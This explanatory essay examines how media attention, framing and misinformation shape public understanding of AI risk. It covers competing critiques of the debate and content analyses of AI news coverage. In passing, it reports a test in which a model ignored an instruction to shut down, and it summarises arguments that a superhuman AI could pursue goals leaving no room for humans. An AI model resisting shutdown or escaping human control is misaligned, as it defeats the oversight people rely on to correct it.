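# How media attention and misinformation shape public understanding of AI risk

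## How news coverage can shape what people believe about AI

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Most people learn about safety tests, lawsuits and researchers' warnings from newspapers, television, social media and one another, even if they use a chatbot every day. Their beliefs about the dangers of AI therefore depend partly on what journalists and others choose to report, how they present it and how long they keep covering it.

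Public discussion of AI covers two broad kinds of danger. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans; the broader term "existential risk" also includes a permanent loss of human control. Present harms are those that AI already causes or helps people cause, such as fraud, lost jobs, biased decisions and deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people).

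Reporters can investigate present harms from AI as they would any other wrongdoing. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) credit journalists with helping to expose the child benefit scandal in the Netherlands and the problems with COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Reporters can't investigate human extinction this way, so coverage of it consists of forecasts, arguments and test results from current systems.

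### Choosing the issue and choosing the angle

Agenda setting means that the amount of coverage an issue gets affects how important people think it is. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, the classic test of this effect, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked each voter to name the key issues, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the political content of the nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that supplied most of the town's political information. The correlation between the emphasis prominent stories gave to each main issue and the emphasis voters gave it was +0.967, where +1 is a perfect match.

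The proposed mechanism starts with editors, who give some issues more space and better positions than others. Readers with little other contact with national politics would take this prominence as a sign of importance and rank those issues higher themselves. McCombs and Shaw quoted the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

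The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it covers only a handful of issues and compares the town's voters as a group with the press as a whole. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that it did not prove the effect, because the press might have been following its readers' interests, or both might have been reacting to the same events. But they argued that voters had hardly any way to follow a national campaign except through the media. For AI, that argument works better on topics people have not experienced directly, such as extinction. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI as We Describe It* that people can try language models, the systems behind chatbots, for themselves, which probably alters how much public discussion influences them.

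Allaham and colleagues found that in the United States, right-leaning outlets gave the most prominence to malicious use of AI, while left-leaning outlets gave the most to its social, economic and environmental effects. If agenda setting works as McCombs and Shaw proposed, a reader of right-leaning outlets and an equally attentive reader of left-leaning ones will name different dangers when a pollster asks which matters most.

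Framing is how a story presents an issue once an editor has chosen to cover it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. De Vreese, in *News framing*, divides the process into frame-building, in which the frame takes shape, and frame-setting, in which it interacts with what the audience already thinks. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. Two reporters could both cover the incident accurately and still suggest different remedies. A story about a careless user suggests education, while one about a company that released an untested product suggests regulation.

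Entman's main evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the safe option would save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result, but 22% chose it when told that 400 people would die. News stories rarely differ so cleanly, and Entman warned that a frame found in a text does not necessarily influence readers. That caution applies to Zhou and colleagues, who examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and posts about language models in health. Most dealt with isolated instances, and when they mentioned risk, they mostly presented it as a matter of wrong information. This frame leaves out a good deal, but a count of texts cannot establish how many readers adopted it.

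Agenda-setting and framing have grown closer since the 1970s. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe a shift from studying the prominence of issues to studying the prominence of their attributes, which is nearly the same as studying framing.

### Why attention comes in bursts

Neither idea explains why coverage surges and then fades while the problem stays where it was. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, offered an explanation drawn from American concern about the environment, which he called the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

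1. A bad condition exists, and experts may be alarmed, but the public is not.
2. A dramatic event brings sudden alarm, together with confidence that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that the problem stems partly from arrangements that benefit many of them.
4. Some grow discouraged, some suppress the thought and some get bored, while a newer issue enters its own second stage.
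5. The issue drifts into a long twilight with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes founded at the peak usually survive.

The fifth stage matters for policy because institutions created during a short burst of public attention can outlast it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that organisational activity peaked during or immediately after the height of public concern. On this account, the extinction warnings of September 2026 would belong to the second stage, and their lasting effect would depend on what governments set up before interest waned.

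Downs thought only some problems went through the cycle. These tended to hurt a minority, to arise from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful few, and to be unexciting in themselves. Biased decisions by AI fit that description well, but extinction risk fits it badly because extinction would affect everyone and makes for gripping stories. The cycle may therefore be a poor guide to how long attention to extinction risk will last. Critics have also faulted Downs for treating issues separately, when one issue can raise or lower attention to another.

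A burst also depends on how a message changes between the event and the public. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares this process to a signal passing through a chain of amplifiers. Scientists, agencies, reporters, activists and friends each filter and interpret information about an event, attach values to it and pass on an altered version. People then act on what they have heard by protesting, refusing to buy or demanding a law. The effects of those actions can spread to other companies and whole industries. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation, yet it led to stricter rules and public opposition that damaged the entire nuclear industry.

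Kasperson and colleagues named four properties of information that can strengthen the signal: its volume, how much it is disputed, its drama and the symbols it carries. They also noted that some events matter mainly because of what people infer from them. In one of their examples, an official resigns on grounds of conscience, and the public concludes that managers are hiding the danger. A researcher who leaves an AI company in protest sends the same signal, whatever the evidence behind the decision. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite a study in which Moussaïd and colleagues observed part of this process. As a message on a controversial topic passed along a chain of people, the perceived risk grew. The signal can also weaken, and Kasperson and colleagues gave smoking and indoor radon as examples of serious hazards that aroused too little concern.

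An availability cascade is a more specific process, in which a belief gains plausibility because more people express it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) bases the idea on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When someone says that a thing is dangerous, others who know little about it take the statement as evidence, and each new believer makes it look better supported although nobody has added any information. Some doubters keep quiet or join in to avoid disapproval. As the claim becomes more familiar, it seems more probable. The claim that each chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water could spread this way, because it is easy to picture and few people can check it.

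Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a dump of more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. Frightening newspaper stories in 1978 led a resident, Lois Gibbs, to organise her neighbours, who at one point took coffins to the state capitol to stay in the news. People who questioned the danger were accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980 Congress passed a $1.6 billion clean-up law. Kuran and Sunstein report that follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents. They also say that such campaigns can do good, since many overcome public apathy about real and neglected problems.

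They do, however, use scientific assessment as the standard for calling a mass belief mistaken. Kasperson and colleagues rejected the contrast between a "true" risk and a "distorted" one. They argued that people care about fairness, control and trust as well as the number of deaths, and that public reaction sometimes corrects an expert assessment that is too narrow. This disagreement matters for AI because anyone who says the public is too frightened, or not frightened enough, needs some measure of the right amount of fear, and experts do not agree on one for extinction risk.

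### False facts, missing scale and contested forecasts

People often call any claim about AI they think is misleading "misinformation." Some of those claims are plainly false. If a post says a country has banned a chatbot when it has not, a reporter can look up the law and publish a correction.

Other claims are true but mislead because they give no sense of scale. Kuran and Sunstein pointed out that Americans heard a great deal about waste dumps and little about deer on the roads, although collisions with deer killed about 100 people in 1996. Each report about a dump could be correct and the overall impression still wrong. Similarly, a headline about 5,000 jobs lost to AI means little to a reader who does not know how many people lose or leave a job in an ordinary month. Checking can supply the missing number, but it takes some judgement, because a writer can choose a comparison that makes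 almost anything look large or small.

Fact-checkers have no record against which to check a forecast such as "AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2100." Even if humanity survives, the estimate may have been sound, because an event with a 10% chance usually does not happen. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about one in ten of the days they gave a 10% chance of rain, but there is no comparable set of cases for human extinction. Critics can still challenge a forecast's premises and reasoning, and some forecasts deserve it.

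Many news stories mix facts, inferences, value judgements and symbols, which Kasperson and colleagues treated as separate parts of a message. "In a test, the model ignored an instruction to shut down" is a statement of fact. "Later models will escape human control" is an inference, and "no company should be free to build them" is a value judgement. A reporter can check whether the test took place, what the instruction was and whether the company described it accurately. Those checks may weaken the inference without settling it.

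Even correcting a plain error may not reassure people. At Love Canal, the health department gave residents test results without explaining them, and residents recalled that the numbers "had no meaning".

### Attention, belief and support for a policy

Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds, belief is what they think is true about it, and policy support is what they want done about it. (Entman uses "salience" in a related sense, for the prominence of a piece of information in a message.) Asking people to name the country's most important problem measures salience. Asking how likely AI is to cause a given harm measures belief, and asking whether the government should license AI companies measures policy support.

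How much people think about AI risk can change separately from how likely they believe it is. Someone may think extinction quite likely but go months without thinking about it, while someone else may read about AI daily and dismiss the danger. The evidence for agenda setting concerns salience, or how prominent an issue is in people's minds. McCombs and Shaw described the evidence that the media deeply change attitudes in a campaign as far from conclusive.

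In Kuran and Sunstein's account, people's support for a policy depends on both how large they think a risk is and how much risk they will tolerate. People also consider what they would lose by avoiding a risk. They know that driving is dangerous, for example, but keep driving because they can see what giving it up would mean. Two people who agree on the dangers of AI may therefore disagree about a ban. People may also say things in public that they do not believe in private, so a change in what they say does not always mean they have changed their minds.

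In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that researchers use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" in overlapping ways. They define acceptance as willingness to use AI, so a person can accept AI in this sense by using a chatbot at work while still fearing what later systems may do.

### What would show that coverage changed opinion

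A randomised experiment is one good way to test whether news coverage changes what people believe about AI. Researchers randomly assign, say, 2,000 people to two equal groups. One group reads an article about extinction risk, the other reads an article about gardening, and everyone then answers the same questions. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference between their answers that is larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the article. But participants read what they are given, see no replies to it and usually answer within minutes, so the result may be a poor guide to the effects of a month of ordinary news.

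Pollsters can study how real coverage affects opinion by asking comparable samples an identically worded question before and after an event. But other things that happen between the two polls can also change opinion, and opinion may already have been shifting, so several polls before the event are much better than one.

Polls can show whether people's views on AI have changed only if the wording of the question stays the same. For example, among 1,000 people whose views never change, 150 might worry that AI will cause human extinction, another 400 might worry only about lesser but serious harm, and 450 might not worry. In May a pollster asks, "Do you worry that AI will cause serious harm?" The first two groups say yes, which makes 55%. In October, after weeks of frightening headlines, another pollster asks, "Do you worry that AI will cause human extinction?" Only the first group says yes,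 which makes 15%. A newspaper could report that fear of AI had fallen by 40 points. Had the pollsters asked the questions in the opposite order, it could have reported a 40-point rise and attributed it to the headlines.

Using the same wording each time removes that error but not others. If two separate random samples of 1,000 people gave 55% in May and 58% in October, the difference could be due to chance, because the margin of error for a change between samples of that size is a little over four points either way. A question can also fail to detect a real change. If the headlines persuaded 100 of the 400 people who feared serious harm but not extinction to fear extinction as well, the share worried about serious harm would stay at 55% while the share worried about extinction rose from 15% to 25%.

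There is not always one correct way to word an issue. Entman imagined an issue that wins 40%, 50% or 60% approval under three different frames, and doubted that anyone could say which figure was the public's real opinion. The usual research on AI attitudes is not well suited to separating these effects. Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed used surveys, and 12.4% used survey experiments. Hardly any of the empirical work dealt with artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical human-level AI at the centre of many extinction forecasts.

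## The main views of what is wrong with the public discussion

Many people who comment on the public discussion of AI risk think it has gone wrong, but they disagree about how. Some say the public hears far too much about extinction, and others say the public ignored the danger for a decade.

### Extinction talk pushes aside people whom AI already harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper, argues that extinction from AI is speculation and that talk of it draws attention away from people AI is hurting now. She and three co-authors made this case in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Their reply, published by Gebru's research institute DAIR (2023), lists three harms that the call left out: companies were exploiting workers and taking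 data to build their products, synthetic media was flooding the public's sources of information, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The four also argued that if people think of a program as a powerful digital mind, they start to blame the program rather than the company that chose to build and sell it. DAIR therefore wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for what their products produce.

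Some of Gebru's allies think the distraction is deliberate. The linguist Emily Bender, another of the four, wrote in a post quoted by Goudarzi (2023) that "AI bros" scream about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy and bias.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a scholarly version of this argument, based on a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove these scenarios, and that the scenarios hinder regulation of the harms AI does now. They cite critics who think bills such as California's SB 1047 turned American lawmakers' attention towards speculative threats. But the bill would also have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable, which is fairly close to what Gebru's group asks for.

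### The alarm is a campaign

In September 2026, President Trump called the fear that AI will take over the world a hoax. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar until that May and still advises him, makes a more careful case. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says that the fear is becoming a panic and that political actors have a reason to amplify it in an election season. He also blames advocacy campaigns and media coverage, according to Mint's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook*. Sacks accepts that AI carries risks but thinks companies can manage them. He thinks companies that can't should step aside, and that companies will be liable if something goes wrong.

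People who see a campaign disagree about who is running it. Sacks points to what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a set of organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that groups connected with the movement have spent money on AI safety for years. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. On this view, these groups' members may well be sincere, but their money has given a minority belief more prominence than it would have had otherwise. Repetition would then make the belief seem better supported, a process Kuran and Sunstein call an availability cascade.

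Others suspect that AI companies encourage fear of AI for their own benefit. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a partisan commentary, draws an analogy with the American meat inspection law of 1906. The large Chicago meatpackers already favoured federal inspection, which had helped them regain European markets. They successfully lobbied for the government to keep paying the inspectors, and the new rules extended compliance costs to their smaller competitors. Similarly, a leading AI company could frighten the public into demanding licences and audits that only a leading AI company can afford. This is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Some critics of the industry share this suspicion. Tenbarge's *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026) describes a billionaire campaign to profit from panic.

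The two accusations are hard to reconcile, because a lobby that wants to stop companies from building their most powerful systems wants a different law from a company that wants to dominate the market. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that Trump himself asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant the question to make the warnings look suspicious, but it is also the obvious objection to the claim that the companies want regulation because it would make them money.

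Not everyone in the administration shares Trump's view. An industry source told the *Los Angeles Times* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried ("It's going to be fine," 2026).

### Serious warnings were treated as science fiction

People who take seriously the idea that AI could wipe out humanity think that reporters and politicians treated it as a joke for most of the decade after 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book-length warning. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers cannot choose the goals that the systems they train end up with, so a system with far more than human ability would pursue goals that leave no room for people.

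They often cite a 2023 White House press briefing at which the reporter Peter Doocy quoted a warning that everyone on Earth would die, and the press secretary remarked on his delivery. In *I Challenged DON'T LOOK UP's Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*, Shapira plays the clip to David Sirota, who helped write *Don't Look Up*. In that film, politicians and television hosts brush off scientists' warning of an approaching comet, and Shapira casts himself as one of the scientists. Sirota agreed that the danger should be "front of mind", but said he was not a doomer.

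Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity by about 2030. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI backed him. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. If these accounts are accurate, the public has been laughing at a fear that many AI developers sincerely hold. Reporters can't check the forecast itself, but they can check Coxon's claim about his colleagues' beliefs by asking them.

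The blogger Scott Alexander makes this complaint about the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, since any system is good at some problems and bad at others and must learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still and will at some point pass humans. He adds that Pinker has doubted further progress at each stage since 2019. A series of mistaken dismissals is a good reason to distrust the next one, though it doesn't show how likely extinction is.

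### Reporters let the industry set the terms

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute at Oxford, criticizes ordinary coverage of AI. He draws on content analyses, which code articles by fixed rules, to argue that industry sources tend to lead the reporting and that reporters often take claims about what AI can do at face value. Many computer scientists complain instead that coverage is relentlessly negative and dominated by killer robots. Nielsen grants that such stories exist, but says that coverage as a whole is generally positive, even uncritical.

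Bender extends the point to the extinction warnings in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. She says reporters listen in wonder to industry insiders, whether they predict paradise or doom, and ignore outside critics or put them in a "sceptics box". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a narrower complaint in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He thinks Coxon was well placed to describe his colleagues' thinking but strayed outside his expertise elsewhere, and that the media too rarely separated the two kinds of claim.

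Part of the problem is that reporters usually cannot test an unreleased model, so the company that built it controls much of the evidence about it. Criticism of their coverage is strongest where they could have asked someone outside the company and didn't.

### The public is angry about an imaginary environmental cost

The writer Andy Masley thinks the public debate about AI's water use lacks a sense of scale and focuses on a harm that hardly exists. *The AI water issue is fake* (Willison, 2025) quotes an essay in which he estimates that all American data centres together, most of them serving the ordinary internet, accounted for about 0.2% of the country's freshwater consumption in 2023.

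National totals for water use do little to reassure a town that has to share its supply with a data centre. The journalist Karen Hao, in Democracy Now!'s *Empire of AI* (2026), describes the industry's demand for land, energy and water as a seizure of resources, and she reports on attempts to take large amounts of fresh water from communities in Chile. Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, who studies AI's water use, has pressed companies to publish more about how much they use, because outsiders otherwise have to estimate it.

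A better estimate of water use would not answer every opponent of data centres, because some object for other reasons. The writer Astra Taylor, for example, says in The New Republic's *How Opposing Data Centers Can Save Democracy* that data centres are not inherently bad, and that the technology can't be separated from the economics behind it.

### Which of these views fit together

Gebru and Sacks both distrust the warnings. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the extinction debate to a family of ideologies that includes effective altruism, the same movement that Trump's officials attack. Gebru and Sacks also want existing law to hold companies liable for harm. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accuses executives of lobbying for self-regulation to escape that liability.

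But Sacks thinks liability is enough, while Gebru's group wants new disclosure rules. In Democracy Now!'s *Now Is the Time to Regulate AI Before It's Too Late* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, explains that liability might fall short because fines and lawsuits come after the damage. A voter persuaded that the warnings are hype could therefore support either much stricter rules or none.

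Nielsen thinks Gebru is largely right about the press, and their criticisms are mostly compatible. But if most AI stories are friendly reports about products and business, coverage of extinction risk can hardly be the main thing keeping present harms out of the news.

Concern about present harms is also compatible with concern about extinction, unless attention to one reduces attention to the other. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, wrote in 2023 for a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study that both deserve urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Marcus rejects Coxon's timetable and says that constant talk of the end of the world has made things worse, but he also defends Coxon against personal attacks and takes many of AI's risks seriously.

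Masley's argument has no bearing on extinction, so a person can accept both his figures and Soares's fears. In Hindustan Times' *Will be bigger than internet*, Trump attributes both the extinction warnings and the complaints about data centres to people who used to warn about climate change. Gebru is a counterexample, since she objects to the environmental damage from data centres but calls the extinction claims overblown.

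### The factual questions that divide them

Each complaint depends partly on claims about media coverage, public opinion, money or water use that researchers can check. But no study of the press or the public can establish how likely AI is to cause extinction. Knowing that a company profits from a warning, or that a researcher is sincere, also doesn't establish whether the warning is true.

Claims about motives are the hardest to test. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru said that the companies were playing up the danger ahead of share offerings and defence contracts, and that they were now using that danger as an excuse not to offer shares. If a motive explains both selling shares and not selling them, neither outcome can confirm it. Private messages, lobbying records and decisions that cost the speaker money are better evidence.

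| Question | What would support the complaint | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Does extinction dominate the coverage? | It takes up a large share of AI stories. | Most stories are about products, business or present harms. |
| Does the industry set the terms? | Company staff and announcements supply most of the sources and topics, and few reporters test their claims. | Reporters regularly use independent experts and check what companies tell them. |
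| Does fear of extinction displace concern about present harms? | People who read about extinction become less worried about fraud or bias, or less willing to support action on them. | Their concern about present harms holds steady or rises. |
| Are the companies' warnings marketing? | Executives privately doubt what they say in public, or seek rules that mainly burden their rivals. | Staff say the same in private, and companies back rules that cost them more than their rivals. |
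| Did a campaign create the public's fear? | Worry rose after funded messages reached people, and not among similar people who missed them. | Worry was already high, or rose just as much among people the messages never reached. |
| Did reporters and officials ignore serious warnings? | They gave the warnings little space or mocked them while many leading researchers were worried. | They had covered and debated the warnings seriously for years. |
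| Is anger about water and power misplaced? | People greatly overestimate AI's use, and their opposition weakens when they learn the true figure. | Measurements show strain on particular towns or higher bills, or opponents have other reasons that survive the correction. |

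## What news coverage of AI risk says

By counting articles, researchers can test three of these complaints: that reporters hype AI, that they spread doom, and that they repeat what the industry tells them. The counts give good support to the last complaint and very little to the one about doom. The results on hype depend on which newspapers and years the researchers study.

### The industry's story

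The best-known early count, the British study *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), combined counting with close reading of eight months of AI stories in six outlets. *Making Robots Public* (Brennen, 2019) lists the outlets as the Telegraph, the Mail, the Guardian, HuffPost, the BBC and the UK edition of Wired. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, according to the Reuters Institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Industry also supplied more sources than any other group.

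The researchers objected mainly to omissions in the stories. Reporters often presented AI as the answer to a public problem without mentioning the debate over its effects, and they treated it as a commercial matter in which governments had little part. Coverage already varied somewhat by politics, with right-leaning outlets focusing more on economics and geopolitics and left-leaning ones more on ethics and discrimination.

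Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors later reviewed 30 studies of AI in the news. Nielsen reports that most found a strong rise in coverage and "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". The review came out in 2023, so it could cover little of the reporting after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It is good evidence about the 2010s, but showing that the press is uncritical today would take newer evidence.

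### How much of the coverage is about extinction

The broadest recent count of this coverage is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers searched GDELT, a database of world news, for 41 AI-related keywords and collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. After removing corporate blogs, outlets without a usable political rating and pages they could not open, they had 42,853 articles from 168 outlets in 27 countries. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify the articles that described a negative effect of AI and to categorize each effect. About 38% of the articles (16,312) described at least one.

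| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, deception in elections | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, loss of human creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control, AI-driven war | 7.2% |
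| Environmental | Energy and water use, carbon emissions, mining | 1.9% |

An article could fall into several categories. Existential risk came fifth of the six and environmental risk last. Less than 3% of the 42,853 articles about AI in the collection fell into the existential category. That category also includes wars and cyber conflicts that follow from a loss of control, so the share for extinction alone must be somewhat lower.

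Two of the researchers checked GPT-4o's sorting by labelling 1,060 of the effects by hand. They agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the model agreed with them much less well, scoring 0.60 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers reviewed its mistakes, they judged that it had put about 15% of the effects in a plainly wrong category, and that most of its other disagreements with them were defensible. They also left out six further categories because the model identified them too unreliably, so existential risk ranks fifth among the six they kept, and its rank among all twelve is unknown. Errors of this size could easily swap existential risk with content safety, which ranks one place higher, but could hardly hide a heavy focus on extinction in the news.

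In this collection, the share of coverage that raised existential risk reached 9.0% in Europe and was lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets raised existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental risk less often (0.7% against 2.4%). President Trump, by contrast, attributes both worries to the same people.

The same team's six-country study covers the same dates and seems at first to contradict these figures. Allaham and colleagues collected 31,252 articles from 115 outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and found negative effects in 12,385 of them. This time GPT-4o sorted the effects into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did much better on this task, scoring 0.90 against 300 hand-labelled effects. "Socioeconomic and environmental"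 harm was the most common category in the American coverage, at 37.3%, and its share ranged from 25.1% in Israel to 44.6% in South Africa.

The domain behind the American figure covers inequality, economic disruption and damage to culture as well as the environment, so the figure doesn't show that reporters take data centres seriously. When the team had counted the environment separately, it got less than 2%. Extinction is also grouped with other risks. Its domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", accounted for 20.0% of the American articles and came fourth of seven, but it also includes chatbots whose safeguards break easily. The six-country study therefore cannot rank either extinction or the environment, and the 27-country figures are the ones to use.

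### The same risk on the left and the right

The American part of the six-country study shows more clearly which kinds of harm outlets treated as AI risks. It includes 7,893 articles from 69 outlets, which Allaham and colleagues placed on a left-to-right scale using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. In outlets on the right, malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles and socioeconomic and environmental harm in 25.7%. In outlets on the left, the two were almost level, at 36.2% and 36.7%.

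When right-leaning and left-leaning outlets covered malicious use, though, they often described opposite political threats. Right-leaning outlets wrote about governments using AI to push a left-wing agenda and chatbots that recommended left-leaning newspapers, while left-leaning outlets wrote about AI that promoted extremist content and helped conspiracy theorists make baseless claims of voter fraud. Coverage of discrimination followed the same pattern. Right-leaning outlets reported, for example, that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour, or the arrest of a woman eight months pregnant after facial recognition wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect.

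On AI safety, left-leaning outlets concentrated on systems that work badly, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on systems that become powerful enough to annihilate humanity. Only 5.8% of the American articles, roughly 460, came from the outlets rated furthest to the right, so a few websites that published heavily could account for much of the pattern. Outlets rated right of centre were quite different from those further right, and gave socioeconomic and environmental harm more attention than any other group did, at 40.2%.

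### Caution in the leading newspapers

Counting risks cannot show whether reporters hype AI, because a newspaper might publish five excited articles for every worried one. Studies of tone address this more directly. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analyzes 208 articles mainly about AI, published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students recorded 40 features of each article, including whether it stressed benefits or costs and whether it used the language of hype, such as comparing AI to the mastery of fire.

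Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Most articles contained no hype, and those expressing disappointment that AI had fallen short of earlier promises outnumbered those making grand promises. Hype usually appeared in a sentence or two connected with someone who had a stake in the product.

The average combines papers that differed widely. Benefits dominated in 58% of the *Journal*'s articles, 38% of the *Times*'s and 29% of the *Post*'s. The *Journal* also supplied 100 of the 208 articles. If each paper had counted equally, benefits would have led costs by only about 42% to 40%.

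The most common criticism, found in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work very well. Only five articles mentioned mass unemployment, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Ninety per cent concentrated on the present. The reporters were mostly sceptical about whether the products did what their makers promised, which gives readers no reason to expect the technology to be dangerous. Their scepticism also reflects the period that Vicsek and colleagues studied, which ended before AI coverage in the three papers surged in 2023. Coverage had peaked in 2019 and then dipped.

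Researchers at Manchester and Groningen examined AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch paper *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian paper *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that begins before ChatGPT's release and ends after it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that they found obvious fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but also more nuance and criticism than earlier accounts of the press had led people to expect. They call the result "mediated technological drama". The phrase is helpful because a reporter can make a gripping story out of a fight over a technology without believing either the promises or the threats.

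These two newer studies rule out the claim that all reporters everywhere repeat the industry's promises, but they don't refute the findings from 2018. They cover five leading newspapers, which are a poor sample of the press, while the British researchers had included the *Mail* and HuffPost.

### Who gets quoted

Journalists' reliance on industry sources has declined much less. Of the 208 American articles, 155 quoted someone who worked for a company, while only eight quoted an activist. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in *New York Times* AI stories from January to March 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's launch, worked in commercial technology. Civil society organisations accounted for 3.5% of the people mentioned.

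Barakat also found that reporters called people from technology companies "AI experts", while one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Barakat works for The Maybe, a firm concerned with the politics of technology, and reports percentages without the number of articles behind them, so the exact figures deserve some caution. They agree with what other researchers found in other years.

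The tone of AI coverage varies with whom reporters quote. Vicsek and colleagues separated people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers describing their own systems, from everyone else. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake, compared with 12% of articles that quoted none of them. Articles that quoted former employees of technology companies were mostly critical, but there were only 32 of them.

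An article's subject may decide both its tone and its sources, so company sources may not be what makes coverage kinder. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company, while one covering a wrongful arrest will call a civil rights lawyer. Reporters can also disagree with the people they quote. Drawbacks still dominated in 38% of *New York Times* articles that quoted only people with a stake, usually because the journalist supplied the criticism. The figure for the *Wall Street Journal* was 7%.

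When news coverage relies heavily on industry sources, readers hear the case for and against a technology largely from people inside the business, and much less from the people it affects. This reliance doesn't settle the argument between hype and doom, because employees of AI companies make some of the best-known predictions of both.

*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) analysed coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* and found that the newspapers most often discussed the social and economic effects of generative AI. When reporters assigned responsibility for ethical problems, they assigned it to society more often than to individuals. That steers readers towards remedies such as regulation rather than blaming a careless user.

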